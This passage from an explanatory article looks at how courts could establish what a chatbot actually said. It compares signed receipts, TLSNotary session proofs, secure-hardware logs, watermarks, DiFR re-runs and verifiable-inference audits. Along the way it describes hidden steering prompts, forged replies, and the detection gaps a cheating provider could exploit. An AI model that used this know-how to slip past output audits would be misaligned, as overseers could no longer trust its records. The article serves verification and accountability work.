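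The opponent should also check how much of the request the receipt covers. The customer's app can include the whole request, leave out certain fields, or include only certain fields. If it includes only the model's name, the receipt doesn't cover the customer's messages, and she could hide a trick prompt. If it includes the whole request, she has to produce every message in it for the hash to match. In the common chat format, the app resends earlier messages with each request, so this would expose an earlier instruction to answer "60 days". A service that stores the earlier messages on its own servers would not give the same protection.

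Guan does not claim that a receipt proves that the reply is true, that a particular set of weights produced it, or that there was no hidden prompt. A dishonest company can sign a false record. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This objection is serious if a customer suspects a provider of secretly using a cheaper model. It matters much less if a customer wants to hold a shop to its own words, because the shop's signature on "60 days" would be close to an admission.

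Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated model. Checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the test. The main obstacle is therefore adoption, since customers can get AEX receipts only from companies that issue them.

### Web-session proofs: a receipt without the company's help

The open-source project TLSNotary avoids that obstacle. According to its *Introduction*, it works without any change to the website's server. The project comes from PSE, a research and development lab of the Ethereum Foundation.

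A browser's padlock means the connection uses TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and detects tampering in transit. But the browser and server share the secret key that protects the data. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a user who holds this key can produce a transcript with any content she likes. A record of a session she ran alone therefore proves no more than a screenshot.

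TLSNotary adds a witness to the connection while it is live:

1. The customer's computer and the witness's computer perform the browser's side of the connection together. They use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with a key that neither holds in full. The shop's server sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The server sends the conversation. The witness's computer helps to process the data without revealing its contents to the witness, and the procedure commits the customer to what arrived.
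3. The customer reveals some or all of the text, with a mathematical proof that it matches the commitment. The server's certificate identifies the website.
4. The witness can sign a statement about the session for people who weren't there. TLSNotary calls such a witness a notary.

If the shop's lawyer runs the witness software, the lawyer doesn't have to trust anyone else's account of the session. A judge who sees only the signed statement has to trust that the notary didn't help the customer invent it. The judge could require statements from several independent notaries, but in a lawsuit it would be simpler to let the opponent or a court-appointed expert act as the witness.

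The witness must be present during the session, so a customer who has already read "60 days" can't prove that first session this way. She can reload the stored conversation with a witness present, but that proves only what the shop's server sent the second time. If a service lets users rewrite replies, as Character.AI did, its server may send the rewritten version, and the proof will still be valid.

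Users can also hide parts of the conversation. This lets a customer keep her address private, but it also lets her hide the prompt that steered the chatbot. The mathematics guarantees only that the visible words are genuine, so a court should normally ask for the whole conversation or have a neutral expert read the hidden parts.

*ProxyGPT* (2024) uses this kind of proof with chatbots. Volunteers put questions to chatbots for people who want to remain anonymous, and a TLS-based proof lets those people check that the volunteers haven't altered the replies.

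Speed depends on the method and the connection. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these average times in a browser, for a request of 1 kilobyte and a response of 2 kilobytes:

| Connection | Joint computation | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 15.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 5G mobile | 11.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Fibre | 4.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The joint computation is slow mainly because the two computers have to exchange about 30 megabytes before the session starts. In proxy mode, the witness connects to the website and passes the encrypted traffic to the user. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes this method as faster but less secure. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* documentation, an attacker can fool the witness by diverting its connection to a site impersonating the real one. The project recommends the joint computation when the stakes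 are high and the user might cheat, as in most lawsuits.

The software supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so it can't handle a site that accepts only TLS 1.3. In May 2026 PSE listed its work on TLS 1.3 as paused, with a production-ready release planned for the second half of the year.

Some developers have replaced web-session proofs to gain speed. The payment application Peer moved its checks to secure hardware at Amazon and cut the time from about thirty seconds to less than one, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), which acknowledges a preference for the cryptographic method.

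### Secure hardware: a receipt from the machine

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When it starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can check this signed hash, called an attestation, to find out what software is running.

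*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses secure hardware to create records for regulators. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. KNOX runs the model on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, both with protected memory. The design is mainly for AI agents, which take actions as well as write replies, but it also works for ordinary chatbots.

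When KNOX starts, it hashes the model's weights and creates a signing key inside the protected environment. The hardware certifies the key. For every call to the model, KNOX then signs one hash covering the weights, the input (the prompt and its context) and the output. Anyone who has the text and the expected hash of the weights can check that this model returned this output for this input.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a related design for asking a model questions about confidential data, such as a patient's notes. Its receipt includes the system prompt and a nonce. If a second model rewrites the answer to remove private details, the environment signs a record of that step too. An outsider who isn't allowed to read the system prompt can still check it against a commitment that its owner published earlier.

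If xAI had published a hash of Grok's system prompt in advance and tied each reply to the prompt in use, replies under the changed prompt of 14 May 2025 would not have matched the published hash. Users could have proved that the instructions had changed without waiting for xAI to admit it, although they would have needed the prompt's text to know what had changed. A receipt with a hash of the weights could also have settled whether the steampunk musician image in the *Getty* case came from a released version of SD XL.

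A hash of secret weights is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running secret weights on an open-source server. Outsiders can read the server's code, use the attestation to confirm that this code was running, and so trust its hash. If the code is also secret, they may be able to confirm only that the same unknown program ran on two occasions.

The receipts add little to the time a reply takes. In KNOX, a hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds and a signature with the certified key about 0.1 milliseconds. All the checks and records together add less than 1% to the running time. Duddu and He needed about a minute to hash a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only once. Both papers cite earlier measurements that put the overhead of running a model inside secure hardware at under 7%.

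A single hardware signature can also cover many users. Duddu and He hash the records in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one hash is left for the hardware to sign. A user needs one extra hash for each round of pairing to check her own record. For a million replies that would be 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and she would not see anyone else's conversation.

The main weakness is that KNOX's guarantees exclude physical attacks. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have recently extracted secrets by placing a device between the processor and its memory, and that the guarantees would apply only once manufacturers defend against this. This matters in a lawsuit because the company accused of tampering may own the machine. If it could extract a signing key, it could sign a conversation that never took place. The risk is smaller if the company rents the hardware from a cloud provider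 with no interest in the case.

Cloud hosting adds another party to trust. An engineer at Ritual, a company that uses secure hardware, complains in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that cloud customers often have to rely on the cloud company's own opaque service to verify an attestation.

The connection to the hardware can also be vulnerable. Researchers at TU Dresden found that several protocols for connecting to attested machines allow relay attacks, in which an attacker passes on one machine's genuine attestation to make another look trustworthy. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post from the security vendor Anjuna, argues that the fault is in those protocols, not the hardware. A receipt that signs the reply itself should be less exposed to this attack, because the signature has to match the text.

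### Genuine receipts for steered and selected replies

All three methods are good at exposing forgery, but they do much less about how the user obtained the reply.

| Receipt | Forged | Steered | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Detected, if the signer is honest | Earlier messages count only if the receipt covers them | Not detected |
| Web-session proof | Detected, if the witness is honest | The user can hide the steering prompt | Not detected |
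| Secure hardware | Detected, if the hardware is intact | The receipt covers the input, but someone has to produce it | Not detected |

A customer who asks the same question twenty times can collect twenty valid receipts and show the court only one. Numbering the requests would help. KNOX already numbers the actions in an agent's run and links them in a chain that breaks if one is missing. If a chatbot service numbered and linked every request from an account in this way, the customer could not present her twentieth request as her first, though she could still open a second account.

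A numbered chain might also have narrowed the dispute in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The publishers could have shown how many prompts their testers sent while revealing only hashes of the unsuccessful ones. Anthropic would not have had to rely on the publishers' own count, though a neutral reader would still have had to check which prompts had failed.

The parties also have to keep the text. Charles Ranson, the expert in *Matter of Weber*, could not have used a receipt containing only hashes to find out what he had asked Copilot.

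### Watermarks as proof of origin

A text watermark is part of the reply itself, so it needs no separate receipt. In the scheme that Camargo describes, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into preferred and other words at each step, and the software makes the preferred words more likely. If half the vocabulary is preferred each time, an ordinary 200-word text will contain about 100 preferred words by chance. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, strong evidence that the watermarked system wrote most of the text. It is very poor evidence of the exact wording. If the customer changes "30" to "60", the count barely changes and the altered reply still passes. A short reply may contain too few words to test at all. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich also showed in 2024 that, for less than $50, an attacker could learn enough about several watermarks from a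 model's outputs to forge them in new text. A watermark may help to identify machine-written essays, but it should not decide a dispute over what one reply said.

### What companies offer and how courts might respond

In late 2026, most customers of commercial AI services still have to rely on ordinary logs. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes logs as the level of proof available in production. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, even logging is off by default. The post also cites a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, in which a server receives its decryption keys only if its software matches an expected measurement. Anthropic called the design an early research sketch.

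The post's description is slightly too broad. Phala, a smaller company that runs open models in secure hardware, has offered signatures over hashes of the request and the response. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not appear to give ordinary users anything similar for text. OpenAI does attach signed information about their origin to images made with ChatGPT, using the C2PA industry standard, but a screenshot does not preserve it.

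None of the court cases described so far involved a signed receipt, and there is no well-known ruling on one for a chatbot's reply. In a US federal court, a qualified person could probably certify such a receipt under Rule 902(13), explaining how the system created it and who controlled the keys.

Under Article 35 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services, a court must presume that data under a "qualified electronic seal" are intact and come from the stated organisation. To create such a seal, a company needs a certificate from an approved provider and a certified device, so an ordinary AEX signature would not qualify. If the headphones shop sealed its chatbot's replies this way, it would have to prove that the chatbot did not say "60 days".

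## Re-running a model to test a disputed reply: DiFR and verifiable inference

Since most chatbots don't issue signed receipts, a court may face two conflicting records of one reply, such as a customer's screenshot that reads "60 days" and a shop's log that reads "30 days". An expert with access to the model could rerun the prompt to see which text comes out, but an experiment Thinking Machines published in September 2025 shows why this test usually fails.

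### Eighty answers at temperature zero

The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times, so an expert trying to reproduce it would have succeeded in less than 8% of attempts.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After that, the texts could diverge further.

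The replies differed because server load affects the rounding. On a busy server, each core of the graphics processor can compute a whole sum by itself. On a quiet one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals.

The fix is to split the sums the same way at any load. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 items into four parts of 250 so that each of four cores has one to process. The replacement always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

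However, the fix slows the software down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. A provider would have to generate every reply more slowly, though almost none will ever be disputed. The expert would also need the same type of processor and the same software versions as the provider, since either can change the rounding.

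### Checking the recorded words one at a time

An expert doesn't need an identical rerun to use DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025. The name is short for "divergence from reference", and the reference is a trusted copy of the model. Instead of asking this copy for a new reply, the expert feeds it the prompt and the recorded reply together:

1. The copy computes the scores of all the candidates at every position, taking the recorded words before that position as given.
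2. The expert uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the original software added to the scores, and finds the candidate with the highest total.
3. If the recorded word is that candidate, its gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the difference between the two totals.
4. The expert averages the gaps, after capping very large ones, and compares the result with the averages for replies known to be genuine.

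With T for the temperature, the gap is:

gap = (winner's score + T × its noise) − (recorded word's score + T × its noise)

A rounding difference that swaps two nearly tied candidates usually produces only a small gap. The swap can't affect the rest of the reply, because the copy picks each token based on the recorded text before it. With the right seed, the copy usually picked the recorded token more than 98% of the time.

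### One altered word

Suppose the shop's chatbot has written "You can return them within" and the next word can again be "30", "14" or "60", at a temperature of 1. The table shows made-up noise values for two seeds.

| Next word | Score | Probability | Total with seed 1 | Total with seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 66.5% | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| 14 | 1 | 24.5% | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
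| 60 | 0 | 9.0% | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 + 3.1 = 3.1 |

If the server used seed 1, the genuine reply is "You can return them within 30 days". Every word has the highest score at its position, so all seven gaps are zero. If the customer changes "30" to "60", that word has a gap of 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4, and the average gap for the seven words rises to 0.2.

In a 300-token reply, the same change would raise the average by only 0.005. That is too little to notice, because honest replies from one of the tested models averaged 0.02 when the reference copy ran on a different type of processor. An expert looking for a single altered word should therefore examine the gap at that word, not the average.

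How much a gap of 1.4 proves depends on the equipment. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on matching processors, only about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12, and one in 10,000 above 1.93, so a gap of 1.4 at the disputed word would be strong evidence of a change. For Qwen3-30B on mismatched processors, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4, so a gap of 1.4 would be much weaker evidence.

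The parties should name the disputed word before the expert runs the test. Even on matching processors, an honest reply of 300 tokens has about a 26% chance of containing at least one gap above 0.12, so an opponent who is free to choose the worst word will often find one. A word that the copy rules out completely may also come from an honest reply, because many services exclude unlikely candidates before the random draw, and rounding can push a borderline word over the limit. This happened to about four in 10,000 honest Llama tokens, so roughly one in nine 300-token replies would contain such a word.

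An edit can also be detectable in later words that the customer left unchanged. Suppose the original reply read "30 days, so you have about a month". The model generated "a month" after "30". If the customer changes "30" to "60", the copy may predict "two months" instead, which produces a second gap.

### Catching a cheaper model

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR mainly to catch providers whose systems don't run as advertised, for example because a company stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save money. They did not test it on edited replies. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models they tested. Each figure is the chance that text from the faulty system gets a worse score than text from a correctly run one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

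| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored work on earlier words cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 98% | 83% | 53% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

An auditor can collect 10,000 tokens by asking more questions, because a provider that uses a cheaper model will normally do so in many conversations. But a court has only the disputed reply, whose length is fixed.

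The experiment closest to an altered word simulated a fault in which 1% of tokens were picked at random from the model's top candidates, regardless of their scores. When the pick was between only the top two candidates, the average gap did not reliably reveal the fault in Qwen3-30B. A score based on only the largest gaps did, but it needed 10,000 tokens, which would include about a hundred random picks. A party who wants to use DiFR to expose one edited word should first have an expert change single words in known replies and measure how often the method detects the changes. In a US federal court, Rule 702 would probably require a test like this.

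A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but only if the provider saved those records when it generated the reply. It is also unsuited to forgery disputes, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model and save valid records, even though the model never chose those words.

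### Why plausibility is not confirmation

Without the seed, the expert can still calculate how probable each recorded word was. In the example, "60" had a 9% chance whether the server used seed 2 and produced it or used seed 1 and the customer typed it in later, so the probabilities can't show which happened.

The same problem appears in measurements over hundreds of thousands of tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues checked replies from Llama 3.1 8B against the wrong seed, only 76% of the tokens matched, compared with 99% for the right one. But the average negative log probability per token, which measures how improbable the text is, was 0.51 with the wrong seed and 0.50 with the right one. Both sets of replies were ordinary Llama text, so a test that ignored the seed would have almost no difference to detect.

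A forger can exploit this by asking the same chatbot to write the false reply, which will then be as plausible as anything else the model produces. Plausibility tests are better at exposing clumsy forgeries. If a word had a one-in-a-billion chance under the model, someone may well have inserted it, but an expert needs the complete input to draw that conclusion. If a customer had first told the chatbot to "answer every question about returns with 60 days", "60" would be very likely, and an expert who never saw that instruction could wrongly call the reply a forgery.

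Hidden text caused a similar problem when Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Outputs from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed noticeably from those of the reference copy. Both companies used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference, so the researchers did not accuse either of running a worse model.

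At temperature zero there is no random noise, so an expert can apply DiFR without a seed. Few disputed replies are likely to have been generated that way, because consumer chatbots generally use some randomness and several newer models don't let customers turn it off.

### When the seed comes from the other side

Even a perfect match shows only that the model produces this text from this input and seed, not when it did so or who saw it. After a customer complains, a dishonest shop could ask its chatbot the same question until it replies "30 days", then put that reply in the log with its real seed. The reply would pass the DiFR check because the model did write it.

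The expert can check this by testing the customer's own copy of a long reply with the seed from the shop's log. If nearly all her words match and the only large gap is at "60", both records almost certainly come from the same reply, and somebody changed the number in her copy. If a quarter of the words, spread throughout the text, don't match, she probably has a different reply, and the shop's log may not be the record of her conversation.

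Finding a seed that produces an existing long text is practically impossible. At an average improbability of 0.5 per token, a random seed has about a one in 10^65 chance of producing a particular 300-token reply. But if the reply is short and only the number was uncertain, a cheat would need about eleven attempts to find a seed that produces "60". A seed is therefore much better evidence if the customer's software supplied it with the question, or if the provider committed to it before anyone complained.

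### IMMACULATE: surprise audits

DiFR needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Two newer proposals would let outsiders check a provider that keeps its model secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) relies on surprise audits. The provider first publishes a hash commitment to a full-precision version of its model. With each reply, it sends the user a commitment to the scores the model used to choose its words, which requires the provider to store about one kilobyte per token.

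An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, asks a question and then demands a proof. The provider has to show, without revealing the model's weights, how far the committed scores were from those of the full-precision model. Small distances are normal because the live system rounds more heavily, but many large ones suggest that the provider ran something else.

The record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply, which is practical only because the provider proves so few replies. The prototype made its proofs inside secure hardware on an ordinary processor, although Guo and colleagues describe the method as working without trusted hardware. A purely mathematical proof would not need secure hardware but would take much longer.

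When a provider had secretly swapped in a smaller model, the test caught between 42% and 99% of the affected requests, depending on the model and the type of question. When it had cut the numerical precision to 8 bits, the test caught only 1.3% to 10.3%. This can be enough for an auditor. If a provider cheats on one request in ten and the test catches 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once:

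1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^3,000 ≈ 95%

A 1.3% chance of detection is useless for a single disputed reply. Guo and colleagues also assume that providers cheat to save money, and they exclude those willing to spend more to deceive somebody. A company that rewrites one embarrassing reply before a trial saves nothing on computing, so the method isn't designed to catch it.

The commitment could still help a litigant, since the provider could not replace the scores later. But the user has to request an audit quickly, because the provider may otherwise delete the stored scores after a set period. A court would also want the commitment to cover the seed, so that the provider could not choose one later.

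### FlashProve-Next: proof of an individual reply

Song's *FlashProve-Next*, from November 2026, is closer to what a court would need because it produces a proof for a particular reply. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and the secret key that generates the random noise. While the model answers, the software records its intermediate calculations. At the end of the reply, the provider commits to that record, and the user keeps the commitment.

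Later, the user or an auditor supplies an unpredictable number that determines which parts of the work the provider must prove. In the main version tested, the provider proves 153 samples, 51 of which are word choices. Anyone with the question, the reply and the published commitment can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The weights, the hidden prompts and any hidden reasoning stay secret.

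Song tested full proofs on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only about 0.6 billion parameters:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to generate the reply | 5.5 seconds |
| Graphics-processor time to make the proof | 450 seconds |
| Total time, including preparation | 570 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 8 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 10.8 seconds |

The whole process took about 103 times as long as generating the reply, so Song suggests proving perhaps 1% of replies. It also worked on a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples. Recording the model's calculations slowed the service by 1% to 13%, depending on the number of users and the length of their conversations.

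The proof is tied to the exact text of the reply. In Song's tests, the checking program rejected altered visible text, a changed hidden prompt, and a model with 4-bit weights. If a customer changed "30" to "60", the edited reply would therefore fail the check, as it would with a signed receipt.

The proof constrains the provider much less. By default, it guarantees only that fewer than half of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule. A provider could change one word before sending and committing to the reply, and Song acknowledges that the system is not meant to catch such small tampering. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources per proof and would still allow a one-word change. The provider can also influence the result somewhat by trying several random numbers of its own before answering.

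This weakness matters less if the dispute is about what the customer saw. If the provider changed "30" to "60" before sending the reply, she still saw "60", and the proof is tied to the text she saw. The weakness would matter if she had to show that the model, and not an employee or a filter, chose the number.

The proof also does not reveal what a hidden prompt said, so in a dispute like the one over Grok, a court would still have to order the company to disclose the text.

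### What somebody has to keep

An expert can test a past reply only with materials that survive from the time. Each missing item limits what the expert can conclude.

| Missing item | What the expert can still find out |
|---|---|
| The seed | Whether the reply was plausible for the model |
| Part of the input, such as the system prompt | Very little, because the missing text may explain an unlikely reply |
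| The original software or type of processor | Whether most words match, though one small gap proves less |
| The weights | How a different model would have answered, which is nearly worthless |

Seeds would take the least storage. At eight bytes each, the seeds for a billion replies would fit in eight gigabytes. But the server has to give each request its own seed. Some services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but have not tried, an adapted test for these services that also requires the small model and a record of how the system arrived at each word.

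Old weights don't take up much room either. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-235B takes about 470 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model usable is harder, because somebody also has to save the serving software and find a suitable processor years later. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes the weights more likely to survive until a trial, but the promise doesn't cover the system prompts, software and seeds behind individual replies.

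A lawyer who expects a dispute over wording should name all these items in the first letter to the provider. US courts can already penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve, and there is no obvious reason to treat a retired model differently from a retired database. A judge would have to weigh the burden on the provider, though. Keeping a stored copy of one model version is a modest request, but keeping the old service running throughout a lawsuit could tie up expensive processors for years. For an open model such as the Gemma version in *Starbuck v. Google*, the expert can usually download the weights, so the prompts and settings are more likely to be missing.

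### Letting a neutral expert run the model

A provider will not want to give its weights to an opponent, and an opponent has little reason to trust a test that the provider ran alone. A neutral expert could run the test on the provider's premises under a confidentiality order and report only the results. US software cases offer a template, because parties often let the other side's experts read secret source code on a locked-down computer. Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706, and German courts routinely appoint experts.

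The expert would first have to check that the provider had supplied the right model. If the company published or logged a hash of the weights at the time, the expert can compare it with a hash of the supplied weights. Otherwise, the expert could choose some undisputed conversations from the same day, preferably ones that users had saved themselves, and re-run them with their recorded seeds. If the replies match closely, the model and the software are probably right. Any small differences also show how much variation is normal, which provides a fair standard for the disputed reply. Ideally, the expert would receive both sides' versions of that reply without knowing whose they are.

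This could have mattered in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where the company said that Sewell Setzer had made some of the chatbot's replies sexually explicit himself. With the old weights, the full conversations and the seeds, an expert could have tested whether the model had generated the explicit words. Without the seeds, the expert could have reported only whether the model was likely to write such things. If it was, that would have weakened the company's explanation without disproving it.

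This costs far too much for most disputes. An edit history or a second copy of the conversation would be cheaper and easier for a jury to understand. Re-running the model makes sense mainly when the stakes are high, the two records conflict, and the provider is suspected of changing its own log.
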